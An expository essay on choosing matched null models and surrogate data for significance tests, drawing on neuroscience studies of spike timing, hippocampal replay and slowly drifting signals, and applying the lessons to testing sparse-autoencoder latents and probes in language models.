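An ecologist can rearrange the columns of a species table without losing information, because the columns represent islands, which have no natural order. A neural recording is ordered in time, and some claims about it depend on exactly when events occur.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Their firing rates change over time, for instance rising when a monkey begins to reach for an object. Some neuroscientists make the stronger claim that groups of neurons fire in patterns accurate to a few milliseconds. For example, neuron B might fire 10 milliseconds after neuron A, and neuron C 15 milliseconds after that, more often than their changing firing rates would predict. If so, the brain may process information using precise spike timing as well as firing rates.

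A long recording of many neurons can contain millions of repeated patterns, most of them coincidences. Coincidences become more common when several neurons fire faster at the same time. A fair null model must therefore preserve the rise and fall of each neuron's firing rate over tens of milliseconds and destroy only the finer timing.

### Six ways to move spikes

The classic method is uniform dithering, which moves every spike by a random amount, typically up to 15 or 25 milliseconds in either direction. Each neuron still fires at about the same rate at each stage of the recording, but the dithering destroys patterns accurate to 5 milliseconds. Too small a range leaves some real patterns in the surrogates, so the test misses them, while too large a range smooths away real changes in firing rate.

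Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, tested uniform dithering against five alternatives:

- Dithering with dead time also moves spikes at random, but never lets two spikes of a neuron come closer than the shortest gap in its recording (or 4 milliseconds, if that is smaller).
- Interval dithering moves each spike according to the neuron's own distribution of gaps between spikes.
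- Joint-interval dithering uses the distribution of pairs of consecutive gaps, so it also takes account of any tendency for short gaps to follow long ones.
- Window shuffling cuts time into 5-millisecond bins and shuffles the bins within each 50-millisecond window.
- Trial shifting moves all of a neuron's spikes in one trial by the same random amount, and draws a new amount for every neuron and every trial.

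Trial shifting moves all of a neuron's spikes in a trial by the same amount, which preserves the gaps between them. It breaks up patterns across neurons because different neurons move by different amounts. These amounts must be redrawn for each trial. If neuron A always moved by 10 milliseconds and neuron B by 3, a pattern that recurred in every trial would become another pattern that recurred just as often.

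All six methods blur sudden changes in firing rate. With most of them, a jump from 10 to 80 spikes per second becomes a ramp that starts 25 milliseconds early and ends 25 milliseconds late. Interval dithering, joint-interval dithering and dithering with dead time also can't move a spike past its neighbours. When a neuron fires 100 times per second, these three methods leave almost half of its spikes in their original bins, so they may miss real patterns.

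### How the surrogates lose spikes

Stella and colleagues looked for patterns with SPADE, a program that had previously used uniform dithering. It works as follows.

1. Cut time into 5-millisecond bins and count each neuron's spikes in each bin.
2. Replace every count above 1 with 1, which is called clipping.
3. Find every pattern, meaning the same neurons firing with the same delays, that recurs at least a set number of times.
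4. Group the patterns by number of spikes, number of occurrences and duration. One group might hold all patterns of four spikes that occur 29 times and last 10 bins.
5. Do the same for 5,000 surrogates. A group's p-value is the share of surrogates that contain a pattern of that duration with at least as many spikes and occurrences.

SPADE then corrects for the number of groups tested and discards patterns that are by-products of others. Testing groups instead of single patterns greatly reduces the number of tests. A researcher with 134 million pairs of latents could likewise group the pairs by their firing rates and the number of tokens they share.

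Clipping deletes more spikes from uniformly dithered surrogates than from the original data, even though dithering itself deletes none. Suppose a neuron fires at 2, 9, 16 and 23 milliseconds. These spikes fall in four different 5-millisecond bins, so clipping removes none of them. Dithering might move them to 7, 6, 21 and 24 milliseconds. The bins from 5 to 10 and from 20 to 25 milliseconds then hold two spikes each, so clipping removes two of the four.

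Real neurons rarely lose spikes this way because their spikes are fairly evenly spaced. In the recordings that Stella and colleagues used, the shortest gaps were about 1.3 milliseconds in one monkey and 1.6 in the other, partly because the software that assigns spikes to neurons can't separate overlapping ones. The most common gaps were between 5 and 10 milliseconds in the neurons they show. Uniform dithering ignores these gaps and makes the spikes resemble a Poisson process, in which each spike occurs independently of the others. For a Poisson process with rate r and bins of length b,

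share of spikes lost = 1 − (1 − e^(−rb)) / rb

Here rb is the average number of spikes per bin, and 1 − e^(−rb) is the chance that a bin contains at least one spike. At 60 spikes per second and 5-millisecond bins, rb is 0.3 and clipping removes about 14 per cent of the spikes. A neuron whose spikes were all more than 5 milliseconds apart would lose none. In the monkey recordings, the difference in spike count between original and surrogate after clipping reached 10 per cent for some fast-firing neurons.

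The loss compounds across neurons, because a chance pattern needs a spike from each of them in the right bin. If three neurons each lose 10 per cent of their spikes, the expected number of chance patterns falls to about 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of what it should be. The original data keep all their coincidences, which therefore look more significant than they should. Stella and colleagues simulated 20 independent neurons firing 60 times per second. A three-spike pattern of one particular duration had to occur 28 times to count as significant with trial shifting, but only 25 times with uniform dithering.

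### Patterns in data that have none

To count false positives on realistic data, Stella and colleagues started from recordings of two macaques reaching for and gripping an object. Each monkey had a 100-electrode array in its motor cortex. Four kinds of trial, each with six stages, gave 24 datasets per monkey.

For each dataset they generated artificial spikes with the same changing firing rates, but independently for each neuron, so that any pattern was a coincidence. They used two kinds of random process. One was a Poisson process with a dead time, a short interval after each spike in which the neuron can't fire again. The other was a Gamma process, which spaces spikes more evenly than a Poisson process but has no strict minimum gap. The table gives the number of significant patterns in the 48 artificial datasets of each kind and in the real recordings.

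| Surrogate | Artificial, dead time | Artificial, Gamma | Monkey N | Monkey L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dithering | 522 | 302 | 203 | 121 |
| Dithering with dead time | about 14 | 52 | 14 | 14 |
| Interval dithering | about 14 | about 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Joint-interval dithering | about 14 | about 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Window shuffling | about 14 | about 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Trial shifting | about 14 | about 9 | 7 | 14 |

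Uniform dithering found 324 patterns in the real recordings, but also 522 and 302 in the two artificial datasets, where every pattern is a coincidence.

Preserving the dead time solved the problem only for data that had a dead time. Window shuffling preserves neither the dead time nor the even spacing of the spikes, but it keeps exactly the same number of occupied bins. It performed as well as methods that imitate real spike trains much more closely, so the number of spikes left after clipping seems to matter more here than how realistic the spike times look.

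Even 14 false patterns is probably too many. If no pattern is real, SPADE's correction should limit the chance of any false finding to about 5 per cent per dataset, so only two or three of the 48 datasets should contain one. Stella and colleagues typically found one false pattern in each affected dataset, which suggests that well over three datasets were affected. The blurring of firing rates may be the cause, since it affects all six surrogates.

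This makes the patterns in the monkeys less certain. Trial shifting found 21 patterns in total, compared with 9 to 14 in artificial data of the same size, so about half of the 21 could be coincidences. Stella and colleagues are more confident, partly because the other five surrogates found nearly the same patterns, with the same neurons and delays. But some false patterns in the artificial data also passed the test with all six surrogates, so agreement between surrogates is weak evidence that a pattern is real.

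They recommend trial shifting for SPADE because it is simple, has few settings and leaves each neuron's spike train intact. A similar method could work for language models, with documents in place of trials. Suppose a researcher claims that one latent tends to become active exactly three tokens after another. The researcher could test this by shifting each latent's activations by a few tokens, with a new random shift for each latent in each document. This would keep the bursts that ordinary shuffling breaks up. Small shifts would not help with signals that drift slowly over a whole document. The test also would not show that the model created the pattern, since the pattern could come from the text itself, where "York" often follows "New".

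### Shuffles that disagree about replay

Matching can also fail because a shuffle destroys more than the researcher intended, as studies of memory in rats show. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, has place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. After a rat has run along a track, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order while it rests or sleeps, but much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay. Some have also reported "preplay", in which the sequence appears before the rat has ever been on the track.

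Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, looked for preplay in 6,749 brief events from four rats that were asleep before running on a track. They used the place cells to decode a position on the track at each moment of an event, and measured how long this position moved in a consistent direction with some random noise. Their test statistic was the share of events in which such movement lasted longer than a given time. They compared it with three shuffles:

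- The time-bin shuffle rearranges the moments within an event. It keeps which neurons fire together but destroys the order.
- The neuron-identity shuffle swaps spike trains between neurons. It keeps the timing of the spikes but destroys the link between each neuron and its place on the track.
- The place-field rotation moves each neuron's preferred place along the track by a random distance. It also keeps the timing of the spikes.

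Preplay was highly significant against the time-bin shuffle (p < 0.001) but not significant against the other two. Replay after the rats had run on the track was significant against all three shuffles. Wu and Wei suggest that the choice of shuffle may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether preplay exists.

Of the three shuffles, only the neuron-identity shuffle and the place-field rotation test whether the order of firing matches the track. The time-bin shuffle also breaks up bursts of spikes that last several bins, so the original may look smoother than its surrogates for reasons unrelated to the track. The same problem arose earlier with latents that are active in long bursts. Activity before the run may well have some order in time, but these results provide little evidence that this order represents a track the rat has not yet seen.

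In *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024) measured how often such tests give false positives. They took recordings from five rats, swapped the identities of the cells to create events without real replay, and counted how many of these each method accepted. The false-positive rate was supposed to be 5 per cent, but it ranged from 2 to 18 per cent across eight methods. When they compared four shuffles separately, the time-bin shuffle detected the most events at the usual threshold but had a much higher false-positive rate than the other three. After they adjusted the thresholds to give each shuffle a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the time-bin shuffle detected the fewest. With the same adjustment, preplay fell to chance level under all eight methods.

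These error rates depend on how the fake events are made. When Takigawa and colleagues made them with the same kind of shuffle that the test used as its null, the test looked much more reliable than it was. Molina and Stone identified the same problem in ecology, that a null model always does well on its own samples. Takigawa and colleagues got better results by requiring an event to beat two or more different shuffles, which guards against the weaknesses of any single shuffle.

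### A random dictionary with the right average

In an SAE, a threshold usually determines which latents count as active, and like clipping, it can undo careful matching. Researchers therefore have to run the null samples through every step of the analysis, then check that they match on the quantities the test statistic uses. A control experiment from October 2026 shows how an average can hide a poor match.

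Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used an SAE to find the same item in different formal systems. One task was to take a mathematical statement written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and find its counterpart among statements written for another such program, HOL Light. The language model Gemma-2-9B read each statement, and an SAE with 131,072 latents converted its activations into latent activations. Yang and colleagues averaged these over the tokens of the statement, and then gave each latent a weight according to its rarity:

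weight = log(N / (1 + number of items on which the latent is active))

N is the number of items in the collection, and negative weights become zero. A latent active on every statement therefore has no influence, while one active on only a few has a lot. The method picks the candidate whose weighted latents are most similar to those of the original statement. Its score is 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, averaged over all statements.

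Yang and colleagues tested whether any large, sparse dictionary would do as well as the SAE. They replaced the SAE's encoder with 131,072 random directions that shared one threshold, chosen so that the average number of active latents per token (122.6) was close to the SAE's (127.8). None of this dictionary was trained, whereas some SAEs learn around frozen random parts. The team decided in advance that the SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It was ahead on 16 of 17 and tied on C# programs. They concluded that sparsity and rarity weighting are not enough, and that the learned features "carry the result".

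But the two dictionaries matched only on average, as Yang and colleagues point out. In the random dictionary, the median number of active latents per token was 50 and the mean was 122.6, so some tokens must activate far more than 50. If nine tokens in ten had 50 active latents, the tenth would need 776 to produce that mean. Also, 11 per cent of the random dictionary's latents were never active on the sample used to set the threshold.

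The single threshold explains at least part of this. A language model's activations tend to share a large component, whatever the text. A random direction that points the same way as this component gets a high value on nearly every token, and one that points the opposite way may never reach the threshold. The SAE avoids this because it learns a separate threshold for each latent.

The mismatch matters because of the rarity weights, as the scores on three of the tasks show.

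| Task | Random, unweighted | Random, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean to Metamath (another proof system) | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Russian terms to English terms | 0.448 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |

Without weights, the random dictionary is about as good as the SAE on the first task and better on the other two. The SAE has a large lead only with the weights, which depend on how many items each latent is active on, and the control didn't match this number. The SAE may lead because its rare latents respond to specific concepts, such as rounding a number down. It may also benefit from having fewer latents that are always active or always silent, since those contribute nothing to the weighted comparison.

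The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole lead. On the HOL Light task, an SAE with an eighth as many latents scored 0.82, and one with an average of 11 active latents per token scored 0.89. So having too few latents, or too few active ones, is unlikely to explain the random dictionary's score of 0.349 by itself. But those SAEs also had a learned threshold for each latent, so we can't tell from them how much an uneven spread of firing rates would lower the score.

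A researcher could match the firing rates of the random latents to those of the SAE latents by pairing each random latent with one from the SAE and giving it its own threshold. If the SAE latent is active on 1 token in 1,000, the random latent should get a threshold that makes it active on 1 token in 1,000 too. This also matches the average number of active latents per token. In a species table, this corresponds to fixing the row totals. The column totals, which count the active latents on each token, may still differ, so the researcher should also compare how that count varies from token to token.

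Even this would not match the weights exactly, because they depend on the number of statements a latent is active on, not the number of tokens. A latent that is active on ten tokens of one statement has the same firing rate as a latent that is active on one token in each of ten statements, but it gets a higher weight. It would be better to match the number of statements directly. The researcher would record each random latent's highest value in each statement. If the SAE partner is active on 40 statements, the random latent's threshold goes between the 40th and 41st highest of these values. Each random latent then has exactly the same weight as its partner, so a remaining lead for the SAE could not come from the rarity of its latents.

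## Slow signals, and tokens from the same document

Shifting spikes by a few milliseconds preserves the slower changes in each neuron's firing rate. Many claims in neuroscience are about those slower changes, for instance that a neuron fires faster when the animal runs faster. Such claims need a different null model, because two unrelated signals often correlate if both drift slowly. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule called such correlations "nonsense correlations". One of his examples was the correlation between the death rate and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England.

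### Mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, took public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and correlated each neuron's firing rate, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. By the standard test, 70.5 per cent of the neurons had a significant correlation. With random numbers in place of the price, 4.9 per cent did, about what a threshold of 0.05 should allow. Meijer then tried several ways to remove the false positives.

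| Test | Neurons with a significant correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 70.5% |
| Standard test, corrected for the number of neurons | 34.7% |
| Shuffling the minutes of the price | 41.5% |
| Comparing with prices from other dates | 5.6% |
| Comparing with prices from earlier and later in the session | 4.2% |

Correcting for the number of tests was enough for the dead salmon, but here it still left a third of the neurons significant, because each individual test wrongly treated every minute as an independent sample. Shuffling the minutes makes the same mistake. The shuffle test probably gave a lower figure than the standard test because it counted correlations in only one direction. When Meijer filtered the slowest trends out of the price, far fewer neurons were significant, so those trends were the main cause of the false correlations.

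### A thousand time points, twenty samples

A signal is autocorrelated if its value at one moment helps predict its later values. Suppose a researcher records two unrelated signals at 1,000 time points. Each signal stays at a random level for 50 points and then jumps to a new one, and both jump at the same moments. The recording has only 20 independent stretches, and the correlation over all 1,000 points equals the correlation over the 20 pairs of levels.

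When two signals are unrelated, their correlation over n independent pairs of values varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). For 20 pairs, that is 0.23, so a correlation of 0.3 or stronger in either direction turns up by chance about 20 per cent of the time.

Shuffling the time points of one signal breaks up its stretches, so each surrogate behaves like 1,000 independent pairs of values. The standard deviation of the surrogate correlations is 1/√999, or 0.032, and anything beyond about 0.06 looks significant. A correlation of 0.3 would exceed those from all 999 shuffles and get a p-value of 0.001, when the correct p-value is about 0.2. About 79 per cent of unrelated pairs of signals would appear significant. Sampling the same signals ten times as often would raise this to about 93 per cent, because it adds time points but no new stretches.

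Even short bursts of activity weaken the evidence that the two latents that shared 144 tokens are related. If each latent is either active or silent throughout each eight-token slot of the text, unrelated latents still share 120 tokens on average. But each chance overlap adds eight tokens at once, so the standard deviation rises from 9.75 to about 27.6. The effect size drops from 2.5 to 0.9, and the p-value rises from 0.008 to about 0.23.

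*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* treats a pair of autocorrelated series as a single trial, and compares testing it to examining one patient to find out whether diabetes and vision loss are related. Similarly, Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment. A researcher with only one recording has to make a further assumption to infer a correlation.

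### Remedies and their assumptions

Harris simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials. He used linear regression to try to predict an unrelated behavioural variable from their activity. The variable was either a series of blocks that switched between 0 and 1, or another slow drift. The standard test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations of each kind.

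The most reliable remedy is to redraw the experimental variable. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a task in which a stimulus appears on a mouse's left or right, and the more likely side changes every 100 trials or so. If the electrode loses a neuron after the first block, the neuron will seem to prefer whichever side that block favoured. The researcher generates many other block sequences by the same random rule and checks how well the recorded activity predicts each of them. The lost neuron's activity will predict some of those sequences as well as it predicts the real one. This method works however much the neurons drift, and it is the only remedy Harris describes that can show causation, but it requires the experimenter to have set the variable at random by a known rule.

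Researchers don't set a mouse's running speed at random, but if they have several sessions, they can compare the neural activity from each session with the running speed from another. Harris asks for at least five sessions, which give 5! = 120 possible pairings and a lowest p-value of 1/120. Swapping sessions keeps each signal intact, including its drift, but it requires the sessions to be interchangeable apart from any real link between the signals. If the electrodes deteriorate from day to day while the mouse also gets worse at the task, the neural and behavioral signals will match within sessions for that reason alone.

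With only one session, a common choice is the circular shift, which moves one signal in time and wraps the values that run off one end round to the other, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 2, 3, 4, 1. This keeps almost all of the autocorrelation but puts the last value next to the first. If the signal drifted during the session, every surrogate contains a sudden jump that the original lacks. In Harris's simulations, these surrogates predicted behaviour less well than the original did, which produced false positives.

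Circular shifts form a closed set, as Ramdas and colleagues require of restricted shuffles, since a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 4 is a shift by 7. But a closed set is enough only if the shuffles also leave the distribution of the data unchanged when the null hypothesis is true, and circular shifts don't do that when the signal drifts.

A truncated shift avoids the join. The researcher takes the middle of one signal, slides the other past it, and discards whatever hangs over the ends. With 200 trials and shifts of up to 19 in either direction, there are 39 alignments of 162 trials each. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), also by Harris, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently proved that this gives a valid test with the statistic

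u = B / (r + 1)

where r is the largest shift and B is the number of alignments, counting the original, with an association at least as strong as the original's. If the original beats the other 38, u is 1/20, or 0.05. The ordinary formula would give 1/39. The larger figure is the price of a guarantee, because truncated shifts don't form a closed set and neighbouring alignments are nearly identical. In Harris's simulations the test gave false positives 2.7 and 2.9 per cent of the time, and it detected real relationships in 100 per cent of the block simulations and 89 per cent of the drifting ones.

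The guarantee requires one of the signals to be stationary, meaning that its probability distribution is the same at every time in the session. A stationary signal can still drift within any one session, as long as it doesn't tend to drift the same way in every session. Yuan and Shou also warn that the test can miss a delayed effect, because the strongest association is then at a different shift. The researcher can allow for a delay, but has to choose it before seeing the data.

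Phase randomisation starts with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its peaks). As *Putting the "dynamic" back into dynamic functional connectivity* describes, the researcher then gives every wave a random phase and adds the waves together again. This scrambles the timing but keeps the power spectrum (the strength of each frequency), and with it the linear autocorrelation. Yuan and Shou note that the method is valid for signals that are stationary and Gaussian (any set of their values follows a joint normal distribution).

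Phase randomisation is a poor fit for SAE latents. A latent is zero on most tokens, while a phase-randomised copy would vary continuously and often go negative. A refinement of the method also gives the copy the latent's original values, but it assumes a Gaussian signal that has passed through an invertible function. An SAE breaks that assumption because it maps many different values to zero.

### Held-out data

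Researchers often guard against false findings by fitting a model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. This also fails with slow signals, because the drift is much the same in both parts. When Harris held out random trials, the unrelated neurons appeared to predict behaviour in 100 per cent of simulations. Holding out continuous runs of trials reduced this to 54 per cent for the blocks and 92 per cent for the drifting variable.

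Studies that compare language models with brains have had this problem. Several reported that GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, predicted brain activity very well in people reading short passages. Some researchers took this as a sign that the brain, like the model, predicts the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain*. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both.

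Feghhi and colleagues built a rival predictor that had no information about language and encoded only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. With the random split, this predictor outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments, and it accounted for 81.5 and 62.7 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. When they kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers reversed, and the middle layers were best instead of the early and late ones. Across layers, scores under the two splits correlated at −0.93 and −0.76, although neighbouring layers are so alike that these figures rest on far fewer independent values than there are layers.

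A probe can go wrong in the same way. If a researcher labels film reviews as positive or negative and then splits their tokens at random into training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognise each review by its topic and style. It will then do well on the test tokens without having learned anything about sentiment. Keeping all of a review's tokens in the same set prevents this.

### How activations change over a text

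Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and most of their context, so their activations should be similar. In *Priors in Time* (November 2025), Lubana, Rager and colleagues measured this similarity in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They show that standard SAE training, which handles each token separately, amounts to assuming that latents at different positions are independent and that every position needs about the same number of them. They used two surrogates to test whether real activations fit those assumptions.

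One concerned the number of dimensions that activations occupy. For a given position, say the 100th token, Lubana and colleagues took the activation vectors from many texts and averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs. The reciprocal of that average estimates the number of dimensions occupied. If the vectors are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the estimate is k.

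For comparison, they shuffled the token positions within each text, which keeps the text's activations but destroys their order. The number of dimensions rose steadily from start to finish in the real activations but stayed nearly constant in the shuffled ones. Later tokens therefore differ from one another in more ways than early ones do.

Lubana and colleagues based their other surrogate on autocorrelation. They measured the similarity between each token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, then replaced the similarity at each distance with its average over all positions. The surrogate therefore doesn't vary with position, while the real similarities varied noticeably. Comparing the two shows this variation but can't give a p-value, because the surrogate is a single averaged pattern rather than a set of random samples.

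Both results mean that activations are not stationary. Lubana and colleagues also found that the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation. Unrelated tokens would account for some of that too. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the activations of 500 unrelated tokens would capture about 22 per cent of the variance even if activations had no preferred directions, and more if they do. A researcher could isolate the effect of context by repeating the measurement with 500 tokens from a different text and comparing the results.

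### Documents or tokens

Shuffling tokens within a document is the right null for a claim about order, such as that activations spread out as a text goes on. It is not suitable for testing whether two latents are related, because it also destroys the bursts in each latent's activations.

For that claim, a researcher can treat documents as sessions, cut them to equal length, and pair one latent's activations in each document with the other latent's activations in a different document, position by position. This keeps every burst, each latent's firing rate, and any tendency to fire early or late in a text. It doesn't keep the number of active latents per token, so the slight avoidance that a TopK SAE forces on its latents would still show up.

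Swapping documents also breaks any link that comes from a shared topic. If both latents are active mainly in French documents, the test will correctly detect a relationship. To test whether the latents are related beyond this shared preference for French, the researcher should swap French documents only with other French documents, so that every surrogate keeps the preference. The researcher can also group documents by author or website.

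A circular shift within each document needs no second document, but it can mislead when latents depend on position. Suppose two latents are each active only on the first 10 tokens of every 500-token document. They share 10 tokens per document. After a random circular shift of one of them, they share 0.2 on average, so the original overlap looks far greater than chance, even though the latents have in common only that both respond to the start of a text. Swapping documents leaves the overlap at 10 in every surrogate, so the test correctly finds nothing beyond position. A truncated shift has the same weakness as a circular one here, since neither latent is stationary. Leaving out the opening of each text would help with these two latents, but Lubana and colleagues found that activations keep changing well after the opening.

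Redrawing the variable is often easier with a language model than with a mouse, because the researcher can write the text. To test whether a latent responds to French, the researcher could toss a coin for each paragraph of a document to choose between its French and English versions. For each null sample, the researcher tosses the coins again and compares the new sequence with the activations already recorded. The test is valid even if the latent stays active for a while after a French paragraph ends. This method can't test a link between two latents, because the researcher sets neither of them directly.

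### Models from the same family

Dependence between samples is also a problem when each sample is a whole model. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (September 2026), Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann compared four measures of how far a language model uses the same internal representations for different languages. They applied the measures to 21 models, then trained each model on tasks in English, tested it on the same tasks in other languages, and checked whether the measures predicted its performance in those languages.

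The 21 models come from only five families, four with five models each and one with a single model. Models in a family share an architecture, training data and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so Holmström and colleagues put the effective number of samples for comparisons between families closer to five. They ran two permutation tests with 10,000 shuffles each. One shuffled the task scores among all the models, and the other only within families.

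| Measure | Correlation with task scores | p, free shuffle | p, within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap among nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| Average neuron correlation | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.405 |
| Overlap of fitted clusters | 0.52 | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| Similarity of overall geometry | 0.14 | 0.558 | 0.931 |

Average neuron correlation measures how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation. When scores are shuffled freely, its p-value is close to the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give. When they are shuffled only within families, 40 per cent of shuffles give an association at least as strong as the real one. Holmström and colleagues conclude that the measure's association with the task scores comes from differences between families, which could have many other causes, such as the amount of multilingual training data. They recommend the nearest-neighbour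 measure, the only one that passed all their checks.

The figure of 0.405 doesn't rule out an association within families. The test statistic was the correlation over all 21 models, and shuffling within families leaves most of that correlation in place, so the test had little power to detect one. Inside the four larger families, the correlations for this measure were 0.90, 1.00, 0.70 and −0.70. Their average, 0.475, would be a more sensitive statistic, and an average that high would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if there were no association. This doesn't establish an association, because the statistic was chosen after seeing the data.

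Even a clear association within families might come from size, since larger models in a family tend to share more between languages and also do better on the tasks. Testing a claim about differences between families would require shuffling whole families, and five family averages again allow only 120 pairings, however many models each family contains. Checkpoints from one training run and SAEs trained on the same model form groups in the same way, so adding more of them doesn't add independent models.

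## Random activity with matched covariance, and directions in activation space

Slow drift is one of several ordinary properties that can make a recording look more interesting than it is. In a recording of many neurons, each firing rate changes smoothly, groups of neurons rise and fall together, and similar movements produce similar activity. In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) asked whether the patterns neuroscientists often look for across the whole population are by-products of these simpler properties. Interpretability researchers face a similar question when they claim that a direction in a model's activations is special, because activations also vary much more in some directions than in others.

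### Rotations in motor cortex

The firing rates of N neurons at one moment give a point in N-dimensional space. As a monkey reaches for a target, this point traces a path, and in a suitably chosen plane, the paths for different reaches all rotate in the same direction. Some neuroscientists take this as a sign that motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which current activity drives later activity, rather than a code for the hand's direction or speed.

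To measure the rotation, researchers fit a single rule to all the reaches:

rate of change of x = M x

Here x is the point's position and M is a matrix that allows only rotations. The test statistic is the share of the variance in the rate of change of x that the rule explains.

Neurons that respond smoothly but at different times can also produce rotations. If one group of neurons follows a cosine curve and another follows the same curve a quarter of a cycle later, plotting one group's activity against the other's gives a circle. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated neurons that encoded only hand velocity at different delays, and their activity also rotated.

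Ordinary shuffles don't help here. Shuffling the time points destroys the smoothness, so any smooth recording will score higher than the surrogates. Shuffling each neuron's responses among the reaches keeps them smooth but breaks the correlations between neurons. The surrogates then spread over more dimensions than the original data, which alone may make a rule for one plane fit them worse. Michaels and colleagues used a modified shuffle that reassigns each neuron's responses but preserves the overall relationships between neurons. By this test, the rotations of the simulated velocity neurons did not depend on which responses belonged to which reach.

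### Surrogates with maximum entropy

Elsayed and Cunningham treat a recording as a three-way table indexed by time, neuron and condition (for instance, a reach to one target). They keep the means and three covariance matrices. The matrix between time points describes how smooth the responses are, the matrix between neurons describes which cells rise and fall together, and the matrix between conditions describes which reaches produce similar activity.

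These matrices constrain the data only loosely. A table with 50 time points, 100 neurons and 10 conditions has 50,000 values, and a full description of how each value varies with every other would take about 1.25 billion numbers. The three matrices contain only 6,380 distinct numbers. Many distributions fit those numbers, and the method uses the most random of them, the one with maximum entropy.

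The result is a normal distribution with a simple form. Take the main patterns over time, across neurons and across conditions (the principal axes of the three matrices), and combine one of each. The amount of this combination in a surrogate is random and independent of the others, with

variance = 1 / (a + b + c)

where a belongs to the time pattern, b to the neuron pattern and c to the condition pattern. The method sets these numbers so that the surrogates have the right covariances on average. A combination is large only if all three of its patterns are important in the data.

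A rotation also requires the patterns to pair up in a particular way. Suppose the activity lies in a plane and each axis follows a mixture of a cosine and a sine. If the activity rotates, the second axis follows the sine whenever the first follows the cosine, in every reach. The covariance matrices show that both axes and both curves contribute to the activity, but not which axis follows which curve. The surrogates pair them at random, so about half of the reaches turn clockwise and half anticlockwise, and no single rule fits all the reaches.

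The rest is an ordinary randomisation test, in which the researcher repeats the search for the best plane on every surrogate.

### What passing the test means

Elsayed and Cunningham tested several published findings, including the rotations in motor cortex, which passed the test. Other groups have since used the method. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* fitted a network model to the activity that follows the end of a sound, then refitted it to surrogates, and found that the model explained the real recordings significantly better. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applied the same test to neural activity recorded from people with paralysis as they spoke.

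The test result depends on how many neurons the researcher analyzes. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations were significant in the full population but not when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match their few muscle and movement signals. A negative result from a small sample of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

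A positive result also does not identify the cause, because it only rules out the means and the three covariances as a sufficient explanation. Michaels and colleagues favour a dynamical system inside motor cortex as the explanation. The feedback-controller study shows that a system reacting to signals from the limb could produce the same rotations, and *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes them to waves of activity crossing the cortex.

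A researcher could apply the method to a language model by using token positions, activation dimensions and texts as the three indices. This could test whether activations follow a common path as a text goes on. However, the surrogates would be normally distributed, while some activation dimensions take rare, enormous values. A statistic sensitive to such values could differ between the original activations and the surrogates even if the activations followed no common path.

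### How much two subspaces overlap

Most geometric claims about language models concern directions rather than paths, and for these a simpler null will do. The year before, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, had used one to compare a monkey's brain activity while it prepared to reach with its activity during the reach. They found the ten dimensions in which the activity varied most in each period, and computed

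alignment = (preparatory variance in the ten movement dimensions) / (preparatory variance in the ten preparatory dimensions)

This measure is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 in both monkeys, although most of the neurons were active in both periods.

With 127 neurons recorded in one monkey and 98 in the other, a low overlap could arise by chance. Ten dimensions chosen uniformly at random out of 127 contain about 10/127, or 8 per cent, of the variance of any activity, so two unrelated subspaces would hardly overlap. But neural activity doesn't fill the space evenly, so Elsayed, Lara and colleagues drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings, which favoured the directions the activity uses. These subspaces overlapped more than the real ones did (p < 0.001), so the activity in the two periods was more separate than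 expected by chance.

In this case the matched null strengthened the finding. Uniform random directions understate how much two unrelated subspaces overlap, so comparing against them makes unusual separation hard to establish and unusual alignment too easy to claim.

### Concepts at right angles

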